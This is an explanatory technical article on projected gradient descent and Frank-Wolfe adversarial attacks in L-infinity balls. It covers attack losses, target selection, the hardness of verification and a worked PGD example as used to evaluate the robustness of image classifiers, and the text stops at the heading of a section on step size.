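# Projected gradient descent and Frank-Wolfe attacks in L-infinity balls, and how they are used to evaluate robustness

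## What the attacks search for and what their results can show

Projected gradient descent (PGD) and the Frank-Wolfe attack are two methods for finding inputs that a neural network classifies wrongly although they differ only slightly from inputs it classifies correctly. Researchers use them mostly on image classifiers, to measure how far small, deliberate changes to an image can lower their accuracy. Both methods start at or near an original image and adjust its pixels step by step to push the network towards a wrong answer, keeping every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. PGD takes a step and then returns any pixel that has gone too far to the nearest allowed value, while the Frank-Wolfe attack moves part of the way towards an image already within the limit.

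In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named such altered inputs adversarial examples. They changed photographs almost imperceptibly, and the image classifier AlexNet then classified every altered photograph shown in the paper as an ostrich. They also compared adversarial changes with random noise on MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, left the digits barely readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. The direction of a change therefore matters far more than its size, and an attack searches for a direction that causes errors.

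### The feasible box, the margin and the attack loss

A classifier receives an image x as a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels and three channels, so x has 3,072 coordinates. The network computes a score s(x, k) for each class k and predicts the class with the highest score. The true class is y.

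The L-infinity distance between two images is the largest difference in any single coordinate. The L-infinity ball of radius ε around x contains all inputs in which no coordinate differs from the original by more than ε. Despite its name it has the shape of a cube, with x at the centre. Part of that cube may lie outside the range of valid pixel values, and an attack has to stay out of that part as well. What remains is the feasible box, in which each coordinate i has its own interval:

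max(0, xᵢ − ε) ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ min(1, xᵢ + ε)

Here x′ is any altered image. Pixel levels are usually whole numbers from 0 to 255. With a radius of 8 levels, a pixel at 100 can take values from 92 to 108, but a pixel at 250 can only take values from 242 to 255. Each pixel's interval is independent of the others, which makes the box unusually easy for an optimisation method to handle.

The margin records how close the network is to a mistake. It is the true class's score minus the highest score of any other class:

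m(x′) = s(x′, y) − max over k ≠ y of s(x′, k)

A negative margin means that some other class has overtaken y, so the network misclassifies x′. An attacker could simply try to make the margin as small as possible. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out that if the box contains a misclassified point, then the largest value of −m over the box is positive. Finding that largest value would settle the matter in either direction. In practice attacks maximise a range of functions as stand-ins for misclassification, among them the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers minimise in training. The general name for such a function is the attack loss, L, and the search problem is

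maximise L(x′) over all x′ in the feasible box.

The attacker still has to compute the margin at the point the search returns, because a high value of L does not guarantee that the model misclassifies that point.

Both methods need the gradient of L, which gives the rate at which L changes as each coordinate increases. To compute it, the attacker must have white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the network, including its weights. Attackers have less access in many real situations, but white-box access suits an evaluation because the aim is to find out whether a bad input exists, and hiding the weights would make one harder to find.

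### The usual radii

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which established PGD as a standard attack, used ε = 0.3 for MNIST and 8 pixel levels for CIFAR-10 (8/255, or about 0.031, on the 0-to-1 scale). *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, kept 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and chose 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. These choices matter because RobustBench is the most widely used standardised benchmark in the field, according to *VanillaBench* (2026).

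The MNIST radius is more than 76 levels out of 255, much larger than the other two, because of the kind of images in the dataset. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) note in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that an MNIST pixel records little more than ink or no ink, and that people can easily read the digits after changes of 0.25 per pixel.

A radius only makes sense if the true class stays the same throughout the box. Otherwise, a change in the network's answer might be correct. This requirement fails at a radius of 0.5, because an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey one by moving every pixel to 0.5. The network can give that grey image only one label, so on a test set with ten equally common classes, no network could be robust on more than 10% of the images. Mądry and colleagues used this argument against a result by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, who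 had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. That figure came from a weak attack that missed the grey image.

Even at a sensible radius, the box covers a narrow class of changes. It leaves out small rotations, for example, which can change many pixels by more than 8 levels. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small perturbations of this type necessary but not sufficient.

### What a found point and a failed search each prove

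A network is robust at x if it classifies every point of the feasible box correctly, so one misclassified point in the box proves that it is not robust at x. A point that an attack returns as misclassified is a candidate counterexample until a separate check confirms that it lies in the box and that the network under test misclassifies it. Once confirmed, the counterexample is valid regardless of how the attack worked or how good it was.

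If an attack finds no misclassified point, either the box contains none or the search missed it, so the evaluator should record the input as undecided. More computation may still find a counterexample, but no number of failed attacks proves that none exists. That proof requires a verifier, a program that tries to show that the box contains no counterexample.

The same asymmetry carries over from single inputs to a whole test set. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly at every point of their feasible box. The original image is one of those points, so an image that the network gets wrong without any attack already counts as a failure. Now suppose an attack returns the point a for some input. The margin at a cannot be smaller than the smallest margin in the box, so the attack can succeed only on inputs where robustness really fails. It may also miss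 some of those. Hence

robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack,

and the two are equal only if the attack succeeds on every input that has a counterexample.

How much the estimate overstates robust accuracy depends on the attack. Mądry and colleagues tested one MNIST network that scored 98.8% on unaltered images and 95.6% against a one-step attack. One run of PGD with 40 steps lowered its accuracy to 93.2%, and 20 runs of 100 steps each lowered it to 89.3%. Their CIFAR-10 network scored 56.1% against a one-step attack and 45.8% against 20 steps of PGD, so relying on the one-step attack would have overstated its robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

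Published robust accuracies have often been too high. Croce and Hein ran one fixed set of attacks on more than 50 published models, and for all but one they obtained a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The reduction was more than 10% for 13 models.

For some smaller networks, the exact robust accuracy can be computed. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) ran a verifier on an MNIST classifier at ε = 0.1. It found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved robustness for all the others, so the classifier's robust accuracy is exactly 95.62%. Across the networks in the study, the verifier also found more adversarial examples than a strong gradient-based attack did, which shows that the attack failed on some inputs where an adversarial example existed.

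### Why an attack cannot search the whole box

The ball contains too many images to try them all. At a radius of 8 levels, a typical CIFAR-10 coordinate can take 17 whole-number values. Each image has 3,072 coordinates, so the ball contains up to 17³⁰⁷² images, a number with about 3,780 digits.

Following the gradient takes far less computation, but it isn't guaranteed to find the global maximum because the attack loss is not a concave function of the input. On a concave function, every local maximum is also a global one, so a method that keeps climbing will reach it. The loss of a neural network can have many local maxima of different heights, and the gradient at one of them doesn't show whether there are higher points elsewhere in the box. Mądry and colleagues found in their experiments that the local maxima tend to have similar heights, though they did not rule out isolated ones that are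 much higher.

Exact methods use the network's structure. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Once each unit is fixed in one of these two states, the whole network is linear, and standard linear programming can quickly search the corresponding part of the box. But n ReLU units can give 2ⁿ cases, as Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) note in *Reluplex*. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks they studied had 300 units each, which gives up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

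Katz and colleagues also argued that the problem is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in the size of the network, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and repaired gaps in the original proof, and showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

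Their construction is short enough to follow. Take a logical formula with n true-or-false variables, made up of clauses of three terms each, where at least one term in every clause has to be true. Deciding whether such a formula has a solution is a classic NP-hard problem. Now build a network with one input between 0 and 1 for each variable and the output

(sum over all inputs of |xᵢ − ½|) − (sum of penalties, one for each clause).

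ReLU units can compute both parts. The first part reaches its maximum, n/2, only at a corner of the box, where every input is exactly 0 or 1. At a corner, the penalty for a clause is 0 if at least one of its terms is true and 1 if none is. The output therefore reaches n/2 somewhere in the box exactly when the formula has a solution. The box has 2ⁿ corners, and an algorithm that could always find the output's maximum over a box would also solve the logical problem.

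*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) states that maximising the loss over a box, as these attacks try to do, is NP-hard for some ReLU networks. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even approximate the distance to the nearest adversarial example within a factor of roughly the logarithm of the number of neurons. The proof is for the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of the changes to all coordinates, so it does not automatically carry over to the L-infinity box.

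These theorems describe the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU units is below a fixed limit. Tjeng and colleagues verified properties of networks with more than 100,000 units, partly because most units never change state within a small box. Exact methods still could not handle large modern classifiers when Croce and colleagues designed their leaderboard, so it ranks models by their accuracy under attack.

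### From one gradient step to repeated steps

In the first attack, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change, in Euclidean length, that would give an image a chosen wrong label while keeping its pixels between 0 and 1. They did not restrict the change to an L-infinity ball. They approximated the answer with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation method, which took a lot of computation. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced this with a single step that takes one gradient computation.

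Their step follows from treating the loss as linear near x. Let g be the gradient of L at x, and let δ be the change to the image. For small δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

The attacker wants the largest possible sum with no δᵢ above ε or below −ε. Each δᵢ appears in one term only and has its own limit, so the attacker can choose them one at a time. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = ε, and if gᵢ is negative it is δᵢ = −ε. In short,

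δ = ε · sign(g),

and the linear approximation rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gᵢ. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). A coordinate with a tiny slope moves just as far as one with a steep slope, since moving it costs nothing under an L-infinity limit. Cutting the result off at 0 and 1 then gives a corner of the feasible box, and that corner is still the best point in the box for the linear approximation.

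The formula also shows why random noise is weak. Suppose all n slopes have the same size c. The sign step raises the approximation by εcn. If the attacker picks each sign at random, most of the terms cancel, and the approximation typically changes by about εc√n, with an increase and a decrease equally likely. For a CIFAR-10 image, n is 3,072, so the sign step raises the approximation by 3,072εc, while random signs typically change it by about 55εc.

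For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, the sign step finds the most damaging point in the L-infinity ball exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s, and the step raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. A deep network is only roughly linear, so the gradient at x may not predict how the loss changes over a distance as long as ε. The step still made one deeper MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of the test images.

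Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, dealt with the changing slopes by taking many small steps and computing a new gradient before each. Each step moved every pixel by one level out of 255, and they then clipped the image back into the feasible box. They set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, with ε in pixel levels, so a radius of 8 meant ten steps. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the repeated version fooled the classifier more often than the single step at radii below 48 levels. They also warned that none of their methods guarantees a misclassified image. Their procedure differs from PGD only in its starting point, which Mądry and colleagues later chose at random within the ball.

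Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published the other method in 1956 to solve quadratic programmes, and Chen and colleagues turned it into an attack decades later. It also replaces the function with a linear approximation at each step and finds the best point of the permitted set for that approximation. In a feasible box, this point is a corner given by the signs of the gradient, as in FGSM. The method moves only part of the way towards that corner before computing the next gradient.

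## Choosing the loss and the target class

PGD and the Frank-Wolfe attack both follow the gradient of the attack loss L, so the choice of L largely determines where they search. They can't use misclassification itself as L, because at almost every point of the box a tiny change to the image leaves the predicted class unchanged, so the gradient is zero. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that attacks using surrogate losses in place of misclassification tend to overestimate robustness.

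Croce and Hein compared losses on 43 models trained to resist L-infinity attacks. The best of their ordinary PGD settings reduced average accuracy to 54.84% with cross-entropy and to 50.42% with the margin loss, defined below. Cross-entropy with a version of PGD that adapts its step size reduced it only to 54.00%. On these models, changing the loss lowered average accuracy about five times as much as changing the optimiser.

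### Cross-entropy and the margin loss

Write sₖ for the score of class k at the current image. These scores are also called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / (sum over all classes j of exp(sⱼ))

The two most common attack losses are

cross-entropy = −log p_y

margin loss = (max over k ≠ y of sₖ) − s_y.

The margin loss is the margin with its sign reversed. Many papers call it the CW loss, after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner.

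Cross-entropy depends only on the true class's probability. An attack can lower that probability but spread the difference over so many wrong classes that none overtakes the true one. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two altered versions of one image in a ten-class problem. The first has a cross-entropy of 1.196, but the network still classifies it correctly, with 30.25% for the true class and 20.24% for the runner-up. The second has a lower cross-entropy, 1.057, but the network misclassifies it, with 34.74% for the true class and 57.45% for another. An attack that keeps the point with the highest cross-entropy would keep the first version and discard the second, even though only the second is misclassified.

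With ten classes, a cross-entropy below log 2 (about 0.69) means the true class has more than half the probability, so the classification is correct. Above log 10 (about 2.30), the true class has less than a tenth, so another class must have a higher probability. Between those values, cross-entropy does not determine whether the attack has succeeded.

On a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, Liu and colleagues found 190 CIFAR-10 images on which the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded and cross-entropy PGD failed. PGD's failed points had a cross-entropy 0.105 higher on average than the Carlini-Wagner attack's successful ones. The margin loss can also fail, because it targets whichever wrong class currently scores highest, and that class's score may never exceed the true class's. On a larger ResNet-34, with 500 steps for each attack, the Carlini-Wagner attack broke 1.57% of the test images that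 PGD missed, while PGD broke 1.84% that the Carlini-Wagner attack missed.

Attacks using cross-entropy can also fail when an adversarial example is guaranteed to exist. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), the researchers ran adaptive PGD at a radius of 255 levels, where the box contains every possible image. Robust accuracy must then be zero for any classifier that ever predicts more than one class. With cross-entropy, the attack left one model's accuracy above zero even after extensive tuning, and the researchers switched to the margin loss.

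### Saturation and the scale of the scores

The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the image is

∇(cross-entropy) = sum over k ≠ y of pₖ · ∇(sₖ − s_y).

The cross-entropy gradient pushes the image towards each wrong class in proportion to that class's probability, and these weights add up to 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability of the true class. When the network is almost certain of the true class, the softmax is saturated and all the weights are close to zero.

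The usual L-infinity step uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate, so a small gradient causes trouble only through rounding. Take three classes with scores 4, 2 and 0, where the first is the true class. Their probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, so the weights on the two wrong classes add up to 0.133. Multiplying every score by 10 leaves the network's predictions unchanged but reduces that sum to about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Standard 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the computer rounds the true class's probability, p_y, to exactly 1, and the true class's score drops out of the gradient. With a factor of 100, the runner-up's probability is about 10⁻⁸⁷, far below the smallest positive 32-bit number, so the whole gradient becomes zero and the attack stops moving.

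Croce and Hein designed the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss to avoid this dependence on scale:

DLR = −(s_y − max over k ≠ y of sₖ) / (s₍₁₎ − s₍₃₎)

Here s₍₁₎ and s₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest of all scores. Multiplying every score by the same positive constant doesn't change the loss, because the numerator and denominator scale equally. The loss lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image and is positive only for a misclassified one. The formula needs at least three classes and is undefined if the top three scores are equal. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) sets the loss to 0 in that case.

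Another remedy keeps cross-entropy but first divides all the scores by the gap between the top two, treating that gap as a constant when computing the gradient. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) call this loss MIFPE in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*. The table shows these losses for the three-class example, along with the probability margin, which is the highest wrong class's probability minus the true class's.

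| Loss | Scores 4, 2, 0 | Scores 40, 20, 0 | Scores 400, 200, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.143 | about 2 × 10⁻⁹ | about 10⁻⁸⁷, rounded to 0 |
| Margin loss | −2 | −20 | −200 |
| DLR | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| MIFPE | 0.408 | 0.408 | 0.408 |
| Probability margin | −0.750 | about −1 | about −1 |

Multiplying the scores by a positive constant multiplies the margin loss and its gradient by the same constant. The gradient's signs stay the same, so a sign step is unaffected unless the numbers become extreme. The probability margin saturates in the same way as cross-entropy.

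An attack can improve DLR without getting closer to a mistake. If the third score in the example falls from 0 to −4, DLR rises from −0.5 to −0.25 although the margin is still 2. Even so, Croce and Hein found DLR steadier than the margin loss across their models. The margin loss did up to 21% worse than DLR on some models and never did more than 5% better.

They also tested the effect of scale on a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues. With the original scores, nearly every coordinate of the cross-entropy gradient was exactly zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the scores by a constant gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness without changing any predictions.

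### One attack for each wrong class

The losses so far are untargeted, so any wrong class counts as a success. A targeted attack chooses one wrong class t and maximises s_t − s_y. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) proposed MultiTargeted, a method that runs one such attack for every wrong class.

The argument for MultiTargeted starts from a linear classifier with one input and three classes. One wrong class gains on the true class as the input increases, but never overtakes it within the permitted range. The other gains as the input decreases, and does overtake it. The margin loss is the higher of two sloping lines, which form a V. An attack that starts on the right-hand side climbs to the right-hand end, where the classifier is still correct. A random start falls on that side half the time, so two tries succeed with probability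 1 − 0.5² = 75%. MultiTargeted always succeeds with two runs, one per wrong class, because each score difference is a straight line and climbing it leads to its highest point.

The same reasoning holds for a linear model with C classes and any convex set of permitted inputs. One run per wrong class finds the largest value of each score difference, and the largest of those is the maximum of the margin loss. Gowal and colleagues generated a million random three-class linear classifiers and ran ordinary PGD with two restarts. PGD found a counterexample for 96.16% of the inputs that had one, but for only 92.39% when just one wrong class was reachable, which they expected to be typical of good classifiers.

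Deep networks aren't linear, so the guarantee doesn't extend to them in general. It can still be a fair guide for adversarially trained networks (those trained on attacked images), because they often behave almost linearly near the data. Gowal and colleagues gave both attacks 180,000 gradient evaluations per image on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. MultiTargeted reduced its accuracy to 44.05% and ordinary PGD to 44.51%. On the MNIST network, with 1.8 million evaluations each, ordinary PGD did better, reducing accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted. That network is far from linear around the test images, so the number of starting points mattered more than the loss.

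The number of gradients MultiTargeted computes per image is the product of the number of steps, restarts per target, and targets. With one start and 100 steps, an untargeted attack computes 100 gradients per image. MultiTargeted computes 900 to cover all nine wrong classes of CIFAR-10, and 99,900 to cover all 999 of ImageNet. Evaluators therefore often attack only the wrong classes with the highest scores. When Gowal and colleagues gave each attack the same number of gradient computations, targeting the two highest-scoring wrong classes was enough to beat ordinary PGD on three of four CIFAR-10 models.

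AutoAttack, the fixed set of attacks that Croce and Hein assembled, uses the top nine. Its targeted version of DLR is

targeted DLR = −(s_y − s_t) / (s₍₁₎ − (s₍₃₎ + s₍₄₎)/2).

The denominator differs from the one in ordinary DLR because the original would equal s_y − s_t if the true class scored highest and the target third highest. The loss would then stay at −1 wherever the attack moved.

Nine targets cover every incorrect class in CIFAR-10 but less than 1% of those in ImageNet. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) shows two ImageNet images on which AutoAttack failed but attacks on other targets succeeded, using classes ranked 18th and 52nd by score. Under the linear approximation behind FGSM, reaching class t takes a radius of roughly (s_y − s_t)/G, where G is the sum of the absolute slopes of s_t − s_y. Ranking targets by score ignores G, so it can place a class that is easier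 to reach below one that is harder. For example, a class that is 2 points behind with G = 50 needs a radius of 0.04, which is outside the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 0.031, while one that is 5 points behind with G = 250 needs only 0.02.

*Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) reports that untargeted black-box attacks, which use a network's outputs but not its gradients, wasted queries by drifting from one wrong class to another. Its method explores briefly, then commits to the leading wrong class. Across 4,500 runs on five ImageNet classifiers, this was nearly as efficient as knowing the best target in advance, while choosing a target at random did very badly. PGD with the margin loss already follows the leading wrong class, so it would probably benefit less from this method.

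### The guided loss of GAMA

Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, wanted the benefit of many targets from a single run. Their Guided Adversarial Margin Attack (GAMA) maximises

L = (max over k ≠ y of pₖ(x′)) − p_y(x′) + λ · (sum over all k of (pₖ(x′) − pₖ(x))²).

The first two terms are the probability margin. The last is the squared distance between the network's probabilities for the altered image and for the original. The weight λ on this distance starts at 50 and falls by 2 at each step, so it reaches zero after 25 of the 100 steps, and the attack then maximises the probability margin alone. The margin ranges from −1 to 1, while the squared distance can be as large as 2 before weighting, so the distance term can easily dominate at first.

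The gradient of that term weights each class's slope in proportion to how far the class's probability has already moved. If a wrong class has gained a lot, the next step pushes harder towards it, an effect that Sriramanan and colleagues compare to momentum. GAMA's published formula and pseudo-code differ slightly. The formula measures the distance from the original image, but the pseudo-code measures it from the randomly altered starting image, where the term and its gradient are both zero.

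The table gives their results for a single run of 100 steps on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 (0.031 for the Zhang model). Each figure is the percentage accuracy under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. Each model is named after its paper's first author, except GAT, which Sriramanan and colleagues trained themselves. APGD is Croce and Hein's adaptive PGD. FAB searches for the nearest point at which the prediction changes, and took about six times as long to run as GAMA.

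| Model | PGD, cross-entropy | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | GAMA-PGD | GAMA-FW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon, WideResNet-28-10 | 61.86 | 61.81 | 60.85 | 60.88 | 59.81 | 59.83 |
| Sehwag, WideResNet-28-10 | 59.93 | 59.61 | 58.39 | 58.29 | 57.51 | 57.50 |
| Wang, ResNet-18 | 52.87 | 52.38 | 49.70 | 48.50 | 48.12 | 48.17 |
| Wang, WideResNet-28-10 | 62.63 | 61.76 | 58.98 | 57.53 | 57.19 | 57.14 |
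| Hendrycks, WideResNet-28-10 | 57.58 | 57.20 | 57.25 | 55.55 | 55.24 | 55.19 |
| Rice, WideResNet-34-20 | 57.25 | 56.93 | 55.99 | 54.34 | 53.77 | 53.88 |
| Zhang, WideResNet-34-10 | 55.60 | 55.30 | 54.18 | 53.92 | 53.29 | 53.38 |
| Mądry, ResNet-50 | 53.49 | 51.78 | 53.03 | 50.67 | 50.04 | 50.08 |
| Wong, PreAct-ResNet-18 | 46.42 | 45.96 | 46.95 | 44.51 | 43.85 | 43.90 |
| GAT, WideResNet-34-10 | 55.10 | 54.73 | 53.08 | 51.28 | 50.76 | 50.79 |

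The two APGD columns differ only in the loss. DLR gave the lower accuracy on seven models, and cross-entropy did on the other three (the Hendrycks, Mądry and Wong models). The choice of loss can also reverse a ranking. Wang's larger model appears more robust than Carmon's under cross-entropy PGD (62.63% against 61.86%) but less robust under GAMA-PGD (57.19% against 59.81%).

GAMA-PGD did better than both versions of APGD on every model, and its Frank-Wolfe variant, GAMA-FW, was always within 0.11 points of it. A MultiTargeted attack on the top five wrong classes beat GAMA-PGD on eight of the ten models, but never by more than 0.4 points.

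GAMA also uses a different starting point and step schedule from APGD, so the loss may not account for the whole difference. In another test, on the Zhang model with 100 steps, cross-entropy PGD left 55.61% accuracy, the margin loss 54.19% and the probability margin 53.94%. Adding the distance term with a fixed weight lowered this to 53.73%, and the full GAMA-PGD attack reached 53.29%. Most of the improvement therefore came from replacing cross-entropy with a margin. With ten steps, the distance term didn't help.

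### Attack losses since 2024

Yu and colleagues later ran GAMA-PGD on a wider set of models, and it failed badly on a ResNet-18 with a defence called neural level sets. Accuracy was still 79.69% under GAMA-PGD and 79.12% under cross-entropy PGD, but the plain margin loss reduced it to 40.07%. Saturation is a likely cause, because every term of GAMA's loss depends on probabilities.

T-MIFPE refines MIFPE by recalculating the scaling factor before each step to keep rounding errors small. With 100 steps, it lowered accuracy more than cross-entropy and GAMA-PGD did on all 15 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255. However, GAMA-PGD was slightly stronger on both ImageNet models, and on one CIFAR-10 model T-MIFPE reduced accuracy only to 47.05%, while AutoAttack reduced it to 39.76%.

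Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, returned to the probability margin and worked out how it relates to the older losses. For the leading wrong class t, the margin loss equals log p_t − log p_y, which gives both classes the same weight. The gradient of the probability margin is

p_y · ∇(−log p_y) + p_t · ∇(log p_t),

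so the balance between pushing the true class down and pulling the wrong one up shifts as the probabilities change. They report that their attack was stronger than existing single attacks on highly ranked models from RobustBench. Those models had all gone through adversarial training, so the result doesn't show that the loss copes with saturated scores.

Other researchers combine losses, which *MOS-Attack* (2025) describes as a recent trend. In *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022), PGD switches losses partway through a run. Among single losses, the margin loss was the most reliable on average but sometimes did worse than cross-entropy. Runs that combined cross-entropy with either the margin loss or DLR were stronger than runs with one loss.

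The SDM attack of Liu and colleagues also works in stages. It first lowers the true class's probability, then uses a new loss to raise the leading wrong class while suppressing the other high-ranking classes one after another. On a ResNet-34 trained with standard adversarial training, SDM succeeded on 58.79% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, compared with 57.28% for APGD and 56.55% for PGD. Against another defence, MART, SDM succeeded on 54.43% and APGD on 49.37%, but the much older Carlini-Wagner attack was close behind at 53.70%.

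SDM was not the strongest attack at the larger radii in Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, although they write that it was the strongest at every radius they tried. At 16/255, APGD succeeded on 92.93% of the images and SDM on 92.63%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the number of stages and steps by experiment, and that a new network or dataset may need different settings.

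## Running projected gradient descent

After choosing an attack loss L, the evaluator sets a starting point, a step size α and a number of steps N for PGD. For one image x with true class y, PGD runs as follows.

1. Set the current point to x itself or to a random point of the feasible box, and save it.
2. Compute g, the gradient of L at the current point.
3. Replace each coordinate of g with its sign: +1, −1 or 0.
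4. Multiply the signs by α and add them to the current point.
5. Clip the result to the ball: any coordinate above xᵢ + ε becomes xᵢ + ε, and any coordinate below xᵢ − ε becomes xᵢ − ε.
6. Clip it to the input range: any coordinate above 1 becomes 1, and any coordinate below 0 becomes 0.
7. Compute the margin at the new point, and save the point if its margin is the lowest so far.
8. Go back to line 2 until the attack has taken N steps, then return the saved point.

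Line 7 matters because a later step can move the attack from a misclassified point back to a correctly classified one. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett et al., 2025) reports that the standard PGD implementations in three attack libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans and ART, don't check for misclassified points during the run. Saving the point with the lowest margin is safer than saving the one with the highest loss, since cross-entropy can be higher at a correctly classified point than at a misclassified one.

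Lines 5 and 6 are the projection that gives the method its name. Projecting a point z onto the box means finding the box's nearest point w, which minimises

(z₁ − w₁)² + (z₂ − w₂)² + … + (zₙ − wₙ)².

Each wᵢ appears in one term and has its own interval, from lᵢ = max(0, xᵢ − ε) to uᵢ = min(1, xᵢ + ε), so the terms can be minimised one at a time. If zᵢ lies inside its interval, the best choice is wᵢ = zᵢ. Otherwise it is the nearer end. In one formula,

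wᵢ = min(max(zᵢ, lᵢ), uᵢ).

The two clips can come in either order, because both intervals contain xᵢ and therefore overlap. With a Euclidean ball, however, projecting onto the ball and then clipping to the pixel range generally does not give the nearest point that satisfies both limits.

### An example with two pixels

Suppose an image has only two pixels, x = (0.50, 0.95), with ε = 0.1 and valid values from 0 to 1. The first pixel can take values from 0.40 to 0.60. The second can take values from 0.85 to 1.00, because its upper limit in the ball, 1.05, is not a valid pixel value. Let the margin be

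m(x′) = 0.30 + 3(x′₁ − 0.50) − (x′₂ − 0.95).

The attack maximises L = −m, whose gradient is (−3, 1) everywhere, so the signs are always (−1, +1). With α = 0.04 and a start at the original image, PGD takes these steps:

| Step | Point before clipping | Point after clipping | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | (0.50, 0.95) | 0.30 |
| 1 | (0.46, 0.99) | (0.46, 0.99) | 0.14 |
| 2 | (0.42, 1.03) | (0.42, 1.00) | 0.01 |
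| 3 | (0.38, 1.04) | (0.40, 1.00) | −0.05 |

In step 2, the second pixel leaves the input range and the attack clips it to 1. In step 3, the first pixel also leaves the ball and the attack clips it to 0.40. The resulting point is a corner of the box and has a negative margin, so it is a candidate counterexample. A fourth step would not move it.

This margin is linear, so no other point in the box has a lower margin, and a single step of size 0.1 would have reached the same corner. Smaller steps help only when the gradient varies within the box, as it does for a real network.

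### Why the step uses only signs

Steepest ascent takes the step of a given length that most increases the linear approximation of L. The best step depends on how we measure length. If length is the largest change to any pixel, the argument behind FGSM applies with α in place of ε, and the best step is α · sign(g). If it is Euclidean length, the best step points along g. As with FGSM, clipping the sign step to the box still gives the point that maximizes the linear approximation among all points of the box within α of the current one.

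A step along the raw gradient moves each pixel in proportion to its slope, so pixels with small slopes move less. In the two-pixel example, multiplying the gradient by 0.0133 moves the first pixel by 0.04 per step, as before, but the second by only 0.0133. The margin is then 0.033 after two steps instead of 0.01, and −0.04 after three instead of −0.05. A real image has thousands of pixels with slopes of very different sizes, and many pixels may hardly move.

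Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, compared sign steps with raw-gradient steps on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255. After seven steps, the sign method had 86.9% of the pixel changes at the limit of ±ε and the network's accuracy was 43.19%, compared with 59.1% and 44.54% for the raw gradient. The team tuned the step size separately for each method. The raw gradients were so small that they had to search step sizes from 1 up into the tens of thousands. Mądry and colleagues had chosen the sign partly because it makes the step size simpler to set.

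Clipping also hurts raw-gradient steps by discarding the excess when a large gradient pushes a pixel far past its limit. A small gradient in the opposite direction can then pull the pixel back inside. Yang and colleagues therefore kept an unclipped copy of the change and added each raw gradient to it, while still computing gradients at the clipped point. This version reduced accuracy to 42.88%, slightly lower than under sign-based PGD. Only 70.6% of the changes were at the limit, so the number of pixels at the limit can't be the whole explanation.

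In seven-step attacks on 19 combinations of network and radius, the unclipped version was stronger than sign-based PGD on 17 and tied on two, but its advantage never exceeded 1.2 percentage points. The ordinary raw gradient was weaker than the sign step on 15 of the 19. In its worst result, it reduced accuracy to 19.11%, while the sign step reduced it to 14.19%.

### Step size and number of steps

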